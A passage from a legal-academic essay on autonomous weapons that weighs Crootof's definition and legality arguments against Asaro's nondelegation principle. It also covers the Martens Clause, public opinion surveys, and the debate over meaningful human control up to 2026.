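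A "weapon system" can be any combination of a weapon and the equipment it needs. It does not have to kill people or even have a physical form. Crootof's example is Stuxnet, which she calls a weapon system made of code. This computer worm probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant.

The clause about conclusions in Crootof's definition separates autonomous weapons from automated ones. An ordinary landmine explodes when something presses on it or pulls a wire. Crootof imagines a mine that detects the same pressure but calculates whether a child or a tank caused it before it "decides" whether to explode. That calculation makes the mine autonomous under her definition. Oddly, a treaty that used the definition would cover this mine, which might spare the child, but not the less discriminating ordinary mine, which other treaties deal with. Crootof admits that critics would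 have some justification for calling the line arbitrary and removing the clause, but she keeps it because she thinks even a little independent analysis is a relevant difference.

"Capable of" means that autonomy depends on what the machine can do, regardless of how people use it. Crootof explains this with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. In SPOT mode, the owner picks a dirty patch of floor and the robot spirals over it. In CLEAN mode, the robot estimates the size of the room and finds its own way around. A Roomba whose owner only ever uses SPOT mode is still an autonomous robot, because it can also run in CLEAN mode. By the same reasoning, the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea has reportedly installed on its border with the North, is an autonomous weapon. It is said to consult soldiers before it fires, but it also has a mode in which it fires without consulting them.

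The Roomba also shows what Crootof means by "selecting". In SPOT mode the human picks the target, while in CLEAN mode the human picks only the area. Similarly, an officer who directs a missile at a particular tank picks the target, while one who sends it to hit any tank in a valley picks only the battlefield. The weapon selects its target only in the second case, even though someone has programmed it to recognize tanks.

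A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator must take some affirmative action about the specific target. A power of veto is not enough. If the operator is distracted or dead, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one that is subject only to a veto will. A supervisor may have thought hard before letting an attack proceed, but the weapon could have attacked without that thought.

An operator with a few seconds to approve the interception of a rocket can do little more than agree with the machine, and Crootof compares such approval to a "rubber stamp". In her view, a weapon is "effectively autonomous" unless the operator has enough time to evaluate what the target is, how much it matters militarily and what incidental harm the attack would probably cause. She took this standard from a list by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Asaro's own organisation. But the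 committee wanted every attack to satisfy the whole list, and Crootof notes that this would forbid many weapons that armed forces already use.

The requirement of enough time fits badly with the clause about capability. Whether a launcher can fire without approval depends on its design, but how long its operator has to think depends on how far away the rocket is. The same launcher could be semi-autonomous against a rocket five minutes away and effectively autonomous against one five seconds away. Crootof accepts something like this because she wants the law to treat weapons alike if they work alike in practice. But she also says that how people operate a weapon is a matter for regulation and does not affect whether it is autonomous, and it is hard to see how both views can be right.

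Finally, Crootof's definition does not depend on what a weapon attacks or whether it is defensive or offensive. A gun that shoots down missiles and a gun that shoots people are equally autonomous if they choose their targets in the same way.

### Which weapons already counted

The Phalanx is autonomous under this definition because its crew can only override it. The larger Aegis system is also autonomous, even on ships that run it in semiautomatic mode. In 2015, the navies of 23 American allies had some version of these systems, and Russia, the Netherlands and Italy made similar guns.

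Iron Dome is less clear. Crootof calls it technically semi-autonomous in her text but lists it as autonomous in her chart of weapons, presumably because the operator has only seconds to approve a launch. But Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, write in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that Iron Dome can operate automatically on programmed parameters while a human has the option to intervene. If they are right, it is plainly autonomous by Crootof's definition, regardless of how little time the operator has.

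The Harpy is clearly autonomous, since whoever launches it does not know which radars it will hit. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The Brimstone searches its path with its own radar, compares each object with a stored signature of the target and ignores anything that does not match. Crootof could not establish whether crews tell it to look for one particular target or for anything with certain characteristics. It would be autonomous only in the second case, but later in the article she treats it as autonomous without repeating this doubt.

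Russia and China also had a sea mine that releases a torpedo when a ship passes. Nobody knows in advance which ship it will attack, so Crootof counts the mine as autonomous too. Its target, unlike an incoming missile, would usually have a crew.

### Why Crootof thinks the class is lawful

A weapon is unlawful in itself if people cannot use it discriminately, if it causes superfluous injury or if states have specifically banned it. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons as a class meet none of these conditions. Armed forces were using them openly, and neither states nor scholars nor "the most vocal critics" argued that these uses were unlawful in themselves. From this she infers that the uses were lawful.

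Crootof's reply contains two arguments. The first is that a Phalanx shooting at a missile over an empty sea is lawful, which refutes the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful. A lawyer can show this by applying the rules directly to the case, whether or not critics have been silent. The second argument is about custom. Customary international law develops from what states generally do and accept as law, so decades of open use without protest are some evidence that no customary rule forbids that use. The less a proposed use resembles what states have tolerated, the weaker this evidence is.

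On distinction, Crootof concedes that the machines of 2015 could not tell soldiers from civilians, but points out that some did not need to make that distinction. The Harpy detects only radars, so it attacks only radars. The Korean sentry gun cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, but it watches a strip of land that both are forbidden to enter. She thinks anyone in certain parts of the zone can be presumed to be a combatant or a civilian taking part in hostilities, and that South Korea might lawfully let the gun fire by itself. Supporters of a ban had replied that a few narrow hypothetical cases should not legitimise the weapons. Crootof answers that this is a policy argument and that the cases are not hypothetical.

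Crootof's Korean example is weaker than she suggests, because North Koreans sometimes cross the border to defect. A soldier who crosses with his hands up is surrendering, and it is illegal to shoot him. The gun reportedly orders people to surrender and checks for signs of surrender, so its legality would depend on how well it recognises those signs.

Crootof suggests a better argument for the other side. Wounded soldiers, unlike civilians, are almost always present where soldiers are fighting, so choosing where to use a weapon cannot remove the need to recognise them. A weapon that cannot tell an active combatant from a badly wounded one would be hard to use lawfully against people anywhere. She replies, correctly, that this affects only autonomous weapons aimed at people, but those are the ones Asaro cares about most.

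### How far ahead a commander can judge

Crootof points out that the commander who authorises an attack is responsible for assessing its proportionality. A machine's inability to make this assessment does not matter if a human has already made it. When South Korean soldiers approve each shot by a sentry gun, for instance, they can make the assessment themselves.

A commander can also assess several possible attacks together. Before launching a Harpy, a commander might consider every radar it could find in the area during its flight and decide that destroying any of them would be proportionate. Crootof thinks this is lawful if the time between launch and attack is short and the commander understands the weapon and allows for what might change in between, such as a bus stopping next to one of the radars.

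Crootof does not think the same reasoning works for a weapon that spends weeks in unfamiliar territory. Engineers were then developing a ground robot, the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, that would gather plants for fuel so it could operate for long periods far from its users. If somebody armed such a robot and sent it out for a month, no commander could foresee whether it would find the enemy in a forest or in a market. She concludes that in 2015 nobody could lawfully use autonomous weapons on extended missions or in unknown environments.

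Opponents of a ban proposed a partial solution based on the US military's existing method for estimating collateral damage, in which the estimate determines how senior the approving officer must be. Engineers could program a weapon to attack by itself when the estimate is close to zero and to refer the decision to a human otherwise. Crootof accepts that machines might eventually satisfy the rule in this or some other way, perhaps more precisely than people do.

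Crootof's limit brings her closer to Asaro than the title of her article suggests. As long as machines cannot assess proportionality, a human has to do it, and one human decision can cover only the attacks that human could reasonably foresee. Asaro needed such a limit and did not provide one. However, Crootof's limit no longer applies once a machine can make the assessment well enough, while Asaro would still insist on a human decision.

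On Crootof's account, a short flight does not make an attack lawful. The Russian drone that struck an apartment block in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was heading for a petrol station in a city. For the attack to be lawful, someone would have had to consider everything there that the software might choose to attack, and who lived next to it.

### The nonexistent nondelegation principle

Crootof answers Asaro directly in a two-paragraph section titled "The Nonexistent Nondelegation Principle". She notes that he presents his principle as law, on a par with distinction and proportionality, but she thinks it is a moral claim, or at best an argument for creating a new legal norm.

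Her first reason is that no treaty requires a human to make "a considered and informed decision" before taking a life. Her second is that state practice, if it is evidence of any customary rule, "points the other direction". Armed forces use many automated weapons that violate Asaro's principle, and few people criticise the weapons for that reason. Asaro acknowledges that such weapons exist, but Crootof says he never addresses how they weaken his theory, and that the accepted use of autonomous weapons weakens it further.

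Crootof is right about the treaties, and Asaro did not cite a provision that contains the rule he needs. No state has had to accept such a provision since. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Crootof's point about practice is more open to challenge.

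### What silence about missile defences can prove

Asaro's principle concerns the killing of humans, and a missile has no right to life, so there was little reason to protest when navies installed guns that shoot down missiles. The lack of protest therefore does not show that anyone accepted autonomous weapons that kill people.

Crootof's case is stronger than this comparison suggests, because some of her examples do kill people. The Phalanx will fire at a piloted aircraft, a weapon that attacks radars can kill their crews, and a torpedo released by a sea mine may drown everyone aboard a ship. States evidently tolerated machines that select an object and kill the people in or near it. This is a problem for Asaro if his principle covers every death that a machine causes without a specific human decision.

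But none of these machines selects a person as its target. Among Crootof's examples, only the border guns clearly do that, and by her account the gun that South Korea reportedly installed would fire only after soldiers were consulted. So in 2015 states had seen very little use of machines that select and shoot people without human approval, and their silence can hardly have meant that they accepted it.

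Asaro cannot claim this restraint as evidence for his rule, though, because restraint supports a customary rule only if states refrain in the belief that the law requires it. Armies may have kept soldiers involved because they feared hitting their own side or wasting expensive ammunition, reasons that Crootof reports from people with military experience.

Crootof claims that people rarely criticise automated weapons for violating a duty not to delegate. Landmines are perhaps the best test of this claim, because an ordinary antipersonnel mine kills a person whom nobody chose. Most states have joined a treaty that bans these mines, but campaigners mainly argued that they are indiscriminate, so the campaign doesn't contradict her claim.

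There is much less silence now. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Human Rights Watch issued jointly with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, quotes an Amnesty director who calls them "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and cites growing reports of their deployment. The campaigners therefore now agree with Crootof that the weapons already exist, but they protest against them. In October 2026 a United Nations committee approved a resolution in which, by the Red Cross's count, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

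It would now be hard to argue that states generally accept these weapons without complaint. But the call for new rules suggests that many governments consider existing law insufficient, or at least unclear. It does not show that an old rule already forbids the weapons. Asaro's principle therefore looks more like a widely supported proposal than a rule that already existed in 2012.

### A rule without a text

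Crootof's first reason would not be decisive by itself, because a binding rule can be implicit in international law even if no applicable treaty states it. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British warships about a minefield in its waters. The treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the court relied on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity". The Martens clause might be another source of such a rule, though Crootof rejects that too.

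Crootof agrees with Asaro about part of what is implicit in the law. Early in the article, she writes that autonomous weapons threaten one of the most fundamental assumptions of the law of armed conflict, that a human ultimately decides whether another human lives or dies. They disagree about whether this assumption is legally binding or is more like a traffic code's assumption that drivers are human.

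The best textual support for Asaro may be Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty to verify targets and take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These must be people, since a machine cannot have legal duties. But an officer who launches a Harpy after studying the area has planned and decided upon an attack. The article seems to require that a human be responsible for the attack, but it does not say that this human must have chosen each target.

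Sari (2026) makes such a requirement even harder to find. Writing about the duty to verify targets, he argues that military doctrine treats target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages. The officer who chooses the type of radar, the area and the hour does some of the narrowing, and the weapon does the rest. On this view, selection is never fully automated, so a rule that humans must select the target would need to specify how much of the selecting they must do.

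To count as law, an unwritten principle should at least explain rules that states accept and not conflict too badly with what they do. Asaro's principle explains, for example, why the law is addressed to commanders and relies on their judgement. Its broad form conflicts with the use of naval guns, radar-hunting munitions and sea mines. A narrower version, under which no machine may select a person to kill without a human decision about that person, conflicts with much less of what states do. But there is less evidence that this version is a separate legal rule, because states had hardly needed to consider the question.

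### What Asaro could concede

Asaro could accept most of Crootof's article without giving up his moral argument. He could agree that autonomous weapons exist, that many are lawful and that no treaty contains his principle, and he had already said that a treaty might exempt missile defences. These points do not show that it is right to let a machine decide to kill someone, and Crootof does not say that they do. She advises supporters of a ban to recognise that their strongest arguments are moral, political or strategic.

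Asaro could also keep his argument from human rights law, at least for now. He claimed that automated killing violates the rights to life and due process, and Crootof's two paragraphs on nondelegation discuss only the law of armed conflict. Even if Crootof is entirely right about that law, it would remain open whether a police force may let a robot shoot a suspect.

If Asaro's principle is only a proposal, he can no longer claim that armies using these weapons already break the law. Soldiers must obey distinction and proportionality whether or not they find them convincing, and a state cannot escape these rules by refusing to sign a new treaty. Asaro would have to persuade governments to adopt his principle, and it would not bind those that declined.

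### A different defence of legality

Schmitt and Thurnher defended the legality of autonomous weapons two years before Crootof, but from the opposite premise. They wrote that an outright ban was premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board". They counted Aegis, the Patriot air-defence missile and Iron Dome as "human-supervised" systems, and called the Phalanx an automatic defence system. In their view, a supervised weapon differs substantively from a fully autonomous one only because a person who can override it monitors it carefully.

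Their position is awkward because they adopt the Pentagon's definition, which explicitly counts supervised systems as autonomous. Crootof adopts the same definition and does count them. So the apparent disagreement about whether autonomous weapons exist is mostly about whether a weapon is still autonomous when a human can veto its actions.

Crootof reasons from weapons in service, so her opponents can question whether a future machine resembles the Phalanx closely enough. Schmitt and Thurnher start from the rules and apply them to weapons that nobody has built. They expect that some conceivable systems would already be unlawful in themselves, while others would be unlawful only if someone used them in the wrong way. Their argument doesn't depend on existing weapons or on what anyone tolerated in the past, but it lacks the reassurance of a weapon that has already worked lawfully in practice.

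Schmitt and Thurnher call a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense" and trust existing law to control the weapons. They expect the United States to give up keeping a human in the loop, partly because enemies can jam radio links and people may be too slow. They argue that a ban based on speculation could rule out some weapons that would harm fewer civilians. Crootof also doubts that a ban would work, but she wants states to write new international rules at once, while they can still influence how the technology develops.

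### What changed in the definitions by 2026

According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is still no universally accepted definition of autonomous weapons, and the most common one remains the Pentagon's, updated in 2023. But the states in the CCW have come much closer to agreeing. Their expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. The report's working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons resembles Crootof's definition in several ways.

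The group's drafts defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. Some delegates worried that the word "identify" would narrow the definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. If a weapon had to do all three by itself, a government could say that its operators had already identified the target by entering a description of it. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), addresses this by adding that a weapon can still qualify if a human sets the parameters of its targets. The Harpy would therefore count even though its users have specified what it should look for.

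Before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded how it understood two disputed points. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and the group had declined to base it on the system's design purpose or primary function. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses for itself. The Roomba's two modes differ in the same way. The distinction would also close much of Gubrud's loophole, since "any tank in the valley" is a class and not a formation that somebody has identified. A Brimstone that a pilot sends after a column he has seen would be attacking a specific group, whereas one that he sends to find armour would be choosing its own targets within a class.

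The ICRC (2026) called the draft characterisation "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. But the characterisation does not settle the law. Türkiye told the meeting that the text creates no new obligations and that its references to human control and judgement set no standard beyond existing humanitarian law. A government can therefore accept nearly all of Crootof's definition and still deny any duty to leave the decision to a human.

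In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Lundgren and Wood argue that definitions like the Pentagon's and the UN group's are still too broad. Taken literally, they say, the Pentagon's covers landmines, military attack dogs and even human soldiers, and perhaps a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. It may also leave out a weapon that is temporarily broken, because such a weapon cannot select anything. They also object to stricter definitions. Britain has replaced its strict 2011 definition with a milder one, but in 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another strict definition, which requires that a weapon can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition makes autonomous weapons illegal before anyone has argued the point.

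Crootof's argument raises a similar worry. She chose a definition that ignores whether a weapon attacks missiles or people, and then found that the class contains many weapons nobody objects to. The definition is legitimate because it follows from her question about human involvement, and her conclusion about the whole class is correct if one accepts it. But the definition makes it easy to infer from "these weapons are not all unlawful" that "the ones that kill people are lawful too", which needs a separate argument.

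Lundgren and Wood propose starting with a basic definition and adding terms for particular purposes. The basic definition covers machine-based weapons that, if they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A drafter can then specify, for instance, which steps of an attack are autonomous, or whether the weapon is for use against people or objects. The Red Cross has already made proposals of roughly this form. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest.

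## Whether public conscience can supply the rule, 2013–2026

Even if no treaty or custom forbids armies from letting machines decide whom to kill, the law of war contains a clause for situations its drafters did not foresee. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to break a deadlock over military occupation. According to a 2018 Human Rights Watch report on the clause, the great powers wanted a new treaty on the rights of occupying armies, while smaller states feared it would protect their people too little. Martens's wording let people who fought an occupier argue that they had some protection even where the treaty gave them none.

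The modern version of the Martens Clause is in Additional Protocol I, and the preamble of the CCW also contains a version. In cases that no treaty covers, the Protocol's version keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of legal principles that come from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its 2012 call for a ban. At the CCW's expert meeting in April 2015, the German chair asked one speaker whether autonomous weapons violate the "laws of humanity" that the clause protects, according to the speaker's essay in Defense One (2015).

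### What the clause adds to the law

Rupert Ticehurst wrote in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997) that lawyers have no accepted interpretation of the clause. On the narrow reading, it is a fallback for when the law is silent. The most restricted version of this reading treats the clause only as a reminder that customary law still applies after states have signed a treaty. Crootof describes a slightly more generous version, in which custom, humanity and conscience should guide states where no treaty applies. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are legal requirements in their own right, and a weapon that conflicts with either is unlawful even if it satisfies every other rule.

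A hypothetical gun recognises enemy uniforms perfectly, never fires on anyone who surrenders and never hits a civilian. On the most restricted reading, a lawyer would look for a customary rule against such guns, probably find none, and stop there. On the broad reading, the lawyer would also have to ask whether public conscience condemns the gun, and if it did, the gun would be illegal.

The narrow reading fits the text badly, because if conscience counts only once it has become custom, the clause had no need to mention it separately. Rob Sparrow makes this point in a post on the ICRC's law blog (ICRC 2017), as does Human Rights Watch. But the broad reading also has a textual problem. The clause protects people through "principles of international law", and a moral feeling is not yet a principle of law, however many people share it. Anyone who favours the broad reading has to explain how a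 shared feeling becomes a legal principle.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". But *Of Killer Robots and Dictates of Public Conscience* (de Carvalho, 2020) points out that the court did not rest its answer on the clause, despite overwhelming evidence of public feeling against nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether a state might use them in extreme self-defence. The court neither adopted nor rejected the broad reading of the clause, under which public conscience can outlaw a weapon by itself. Still, if that reading were right, nuclear weapons would seem to be the obvious case.

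The jurist Antonio Cassese proposed a reading between these two. He thought lawyers should interpret an existing rule in line with humanity and public conscience when its meaning is unclear. On this view, they can use the clause to choose between two possible meanings of a rule that states have already accepted, but not to create a prohibition.

### A rule that is being born

In "Jus Nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause", a chapter in *Robot Law* (2016), Asaro treats the clause as a way to recognise a rule while it is still forming. The Latin phrase refers to law that is being born. He thinks one such rule is already visible, and Crootof (2016) quotes him in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* as saying that "there is already an emerging norm concerning meaningful human control" over targeting and violent force.

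Asaro distinguishes public conscience from public opinion. By de Carvalho's account, he thinks conscience includes a feeling of duty, so a poll cannot measure it directly, although good opinion research may help show which way it leans. He also suggests that the principles of humanity could come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which would bring the declaration's idea of human dignity into the law of war.

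In 2016 Asaro described the rule as still emerging, but in 2012 he had written that the law already contained his principle implicitly. A rule that was still emerging in 2016 can hardly have bound armies in 2012. He could say that the law had always contained the moral idea and that states were only beginning to put it into words, but armies would still have had no clear rule to follow in the meantime.

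The new claim is easier to defend, and it gives the Martens clause a role. A norm that is still becoming law does not normally bind anyone. On the broad reading, the clause could give it force early, because the clause can protect people on grounds of conscience before states have followed a practice long enough to create custom. Tyler Evans saw the same possibility in *At War with the Robots* (2013). He called the clause a "tenuous but discernible" threat to autonomous weapons, partly because it could prohibit them before they existed, whereas distinction and proportionality require lawyers to examine a weapon's use and effects. On the narrow reading, however, Asaro's claim that a norm is emerging is only a prediction about future law.

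Asaro's own organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), had once been more modest. Its 2010 Berlin Statement declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force in war. According to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the committee did not claim that any body of law or philosophy could prove this, but "declared a new principle."

Like Asaro, O'Connell saw a norm developing, and wrote in *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) that discussion was building towards one against fully autonomous decisions to kill. Crootof herself reported in 2016 that many states had endorsed meaningful human control, and that some writers considered it already binding custom because nobody opposed it.

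But Crootof also showed why the agreement might have little substance. One state may think that control requires a human to approve each action, another that a veto is enough, and a third that people exercise control when they write the program. If the third state is right, the emerging norm permits what Asaro wants to forbid. In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that this is "exactly where the international consensus stops". Crootof could accept that principle without changing her position, since she thinks the commander who launches a Harpy is responsible for what it attacks.

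A norm can also emerge without becoming law. Bode (2025) distinguishes social norms from legal ones and notes that human control could be either. If it is only a social norm, a general who lets a gun select its human targets might face disgust at home and abroad without breaking any legal rule.

The norm may not develop in Asaro's direction either. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, criticise theories that trace new norms mainly to deliberation and neglect practice. When a navy runs an automatic gun for thirty years, its officers learn how much human involvement is normal. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* applies this argument to weapons already in service, which have set precedents for giving up human control. A country's armed forces might therefore be establishing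 a different norm from the one its diplomats are announcing in Geneva.

### Crootof's objections

Crootof argued in 2015 that the Martens clause was a weak basis for a ban, partly because lawyers usually cite it to supplement other legal reasoning. She also questioned whether it applies at all. It covers only cases that no treaty covers, and autonomous weapons are already subject to the law of armed conflict, human rights law, the law of the sea and several other bodies of law.

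This objection seems too broad. The general rules of the law of armed conflict apply to every weapon, so if they were enough to exclude the clause, it could never apply to a new one. That would be hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's description of the clause as effective in dealing with changing technology. Human Rights Watch replies that existing law has only general rules for these weapons. It also cites the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, which explains that the clause prevents anyone from assuming that whatever a treaty does not explicitly prohibit is permitted.

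Crootof's objection is stronger when applied to a particular complaint than to a whole class of weapons. If the complaint is that a gun kills too many civilians, the rules of distinction and proportionality deal with it, so there is no gap to fill. But existing rules do not clearly address the complaint that no human chose the person who died. Lawyers then have to decide whether the law has no rule because nobody considered the question or because it leaves states free to act.

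Crootof also argued that the autonomous weapons in use had drawn no criticism for violating humanity or public conscience. This argument has the same limits as her argument from custom, because most of those weapons shot at missiles. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) acknowledges that the Phalanx and Iron Dome have existed for years, but distinguishes them because armed forces have used such systems against limited types of target, for limited periods and in limited areas. The organisation wants a treaty to ban weapons that target people or inherently operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the others. A rule drawn from even the leading campaigners' protests would therefore be narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

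Her last objection concerned the survey that supporters of a ban cited most often.

### What the surveys asked

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed about 1,000 Americans in 2013. She asked how they felt about the trend towards "completely autonomous" weapons in war that could "independently make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". To see whether the name mattered, she called them "robotic weapons" for some respondents and "lethal robots" for others. About 55% of respondents were opposed, 26% were in favour, and the rest had no clear view. Campaigners quote a figure of 68% opposed, which leaves out the people without an opinion.

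Crootof objected that this description could suggest a weapon with no restraints at all. She was not surprised that most people disliked the idea, but thought nobody knew how many would oppose a weapon that chose its own targets within limits that people had programmed. She is right that the survey did not measure this. But respondents did learn from the description that no human would be in the loop, and some may have objected to precisely that. A pollster could separate the two reactions by telling half the sample that the weapon attacks only tanks inside a marked battlefield, and telling the other half nothing about limits.

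Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, ran two similar survey experiments on Americans, published in 2016, in which he varied the circumstances of use that respondents read about. People were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. If support depends on what a rival is building, the opposition looks more like caution than like something conscience "dictates", although people can hold a moral conviction and still make exceptions under pressure, as many do with torture.

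Both studies covered only the United States, which has the most powerful armed forces. In December 2018 the polling firm Ipsos, working for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, asked people in 26 countries about lethal autonomous weapons and found 61% opposed and 22% in favour. Asked why, two-thirds of the opponents chose the answer that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. This is closer to Asaro's idea of conscience than a bare majority is, because these people gave a moral reason as well as a preference. However, they picked the reason from a list, which is much easier than thinking of it, and the poll's sponsor was campaigning for a ban.

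The most careful comparison so far is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated three lethal and three non-lethal military uses of AI. In each group, the AI advised a person in one use, acted with a human in the loop in another and acted autonomously in the third.

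In all nine countries, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of the six uses. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and fell as automation increased. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions tended to oppose autonomous killing but did not broadly oppose military AI. This is good evidence that people distinguish autonomous killing, which is Asaro's concern, from software that merely helps an officer. It also partly answers Crootof's worry that people were reacting to robots in general.

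The other results help him less. Across the six uses combined, the best predictor of support was whether a respondent thought AI was beneficial, followed by how hawkish the respondent was. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of AI may matter more than fear of killer robots. If so, opinion on military AI could shift because people come to like chatbots, which has no bearing on whether a machine should be allowed to kill. They had also expected people who see AI as risky to be less supportive of its military use but found the opposite, perhaps because some of those people think their own side needs it. They describe the public as "conditionally permissive". A use can rank last of six in every country without a majority rejecting it, so the ranking alone does not establish a worldwide prohibition.

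### From opinion to conscience

Sparrow doubts that polls can show what public conscience requires. In his ICRC post he argues that the relevant public is the whole world, which nobody knows how to poll reliably. Answers change with the wording of the question, and few respondents know much about the weapons. Opinion can also change quickly, and a law that depended on it would change too, so a film's release could make a legal weapon illegal within months.

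Human Rights Watch puts more weight on open letters from scientists, religious leaders and others who have thought about the issue for longer. Sparrow is wary of experts as well, because those who know most about new weapons often live in the countries that develop them and work closely with the armed forces. These ties should bias experts in favor of the weapons, which is a reason to take roboticists seriously when they ask for a ban. But people who sign open letters select themselves, and the letters do not record how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

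Sparrow proposes treating public conscience as the conclusion of an open and inclusive debate in which people have to give reasons that could persuade others. He distinguishes this from "the conscience of the public", which is the sum of what individuals happen to think. His proposal would explain why a considered argument counts for more than an answer to a pollster, but it does not settle who decides that the debate is over. The closest thing to such a debate has been the CCW's meetings, where governments, campaigners and scholars have argued since 2014. These meetings have produced broad agreement that humans must remain responsible, but no agreement that a human must choose each person who is killed.

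On the narrow reading, surveys and open letters count for very little. Government statements count if they show that states believe the law already forbids something. According to Human Rights Watch, 26 states supported a ban by 2018, and more than 100 wanted some kind of binding instrument. But these states were calling for new law, and several major military powers have resisted a ban, so the evidence falls far short of satisfying the narrow reading.

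The broad reading is harder to rule out. Survey respondents, experts and most governments seem to agree that there is something especially wrong with machines that select and kill people by themselves. A court that accepted the broad reading could reasonably call this a matter of conscience. To turn it into a rule, though, the court would need to know what conscience requires, and there is no such agreement on that. Human Rights Watch treats the call for meaningful human control as "effectively equivalent" to a ban on weapons that lack it, but this helps only if states mean the same thing by control. Horowitz's results add a further difficulty, since they suggest that people object less when their own soldiers are in danger, as soldiers usually are in war.

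It would be hard to argue that public conscience supports even a narrow rule against autonomous weapons killing people if populations under attack came to accept these weapons after an informed public debate, or if governments that now call for a ban began using them against soldiers. Asaro's case would be much stronger if a country at war gave up an effective weapon of this kind and said it believed it had a duty to do so.

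Cassese's reading of the Martens Clause probably helps Asaro the most at present. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I leaves open how much the people who order an attack must decide themselves. If that is a real doubt, the Martens Clause would favour the interpretation that better fits public conscience. Lawyers could then argue that anyone who sends a machine to kill people must know a good deal about whom it will find. This would restrict a weapon that searches a whole province for soldiers for a week. It might still allow an officer to send a weapon against a trench he has just observed, even though the machine picks which soldiers to shoot.

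## What meaningful human control requires, 2014–2026

Since 2014, the debate over how much a person must know and decide before a machine attacks has largely been about the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase to the debate. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the group wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. Crootof traces the phrase's influence to a briefing paper that Article 36 wrote for the CCW's expert meeting in 2014.

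The group's case rests on two premises that few people would dispute. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him to, without understanding why, is not really in control. The group admitted that any adjective before "human control" would be ambiguous. It preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", which varies with the context, and to "effective" or "sufficient", which depend on the outcome someone has in mind.

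Governments accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" much more readily than the idea of a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest several reasons. Diplomats can understand the phrase without knowing any engineering, and it is vague enough for delegations with different positions to accept. It also let them stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins, a debate that had made no progress, and discuss how much control people should keep.

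### Three states that agree on a phrase

Crootof imagines three states, X, Y and Z, that all endorse meaningful human control. If an officer wanted to send a Harpy to look for radar trucks, State X would forbid it because it requires an informed person to approve each action. State Y, which requires only a human veto, would allow it only if somebody could follow the flight and call off the attack. State Z would allow it because it counts programming as control.

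Campaigners for a ban prefer State X's reading, because it leaves only semi-autonomous weapons legal. The political scientist Charli Carpenter reported from the 2014 meeting that an American delegate had implied something close to State Z's reading. The delegate reasoned that humans would of course control autonomous weapons, since the people who create them are responsible for the programming. Mark Gubrud answered this view in 2016 by arguing that someone who has programmed a machine and is satisfied that it decides correctly is still not controlling it when it decides.

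Gubrud seems right about the ordinary meaning of "control". A parent who raised a child well does not control what the child does at forty. But people sometimes control events in advance, as when an engineer sets a thermostat and leaves the building. A weapon that does exactly what its programmer foresaw is more like the thermostat. State Z's reading is therefore more plausible the more predictable the weapon is.

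The three states could also disagree about what people have to control. People might have to control the whole weapon, only its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, or each attack. Within an attack, a person might control why someone becomes a target, how much force the weapon uses, who gets hurt, when, or where. A general who writes the rules of engagement exercises a different kind of control from the commander who orders an attack, and the soldier who carries out the order may exercise a third kind. At the 2015 expert meeting, several states said that the concept of meaningful human control was too vague and subjective to add much.

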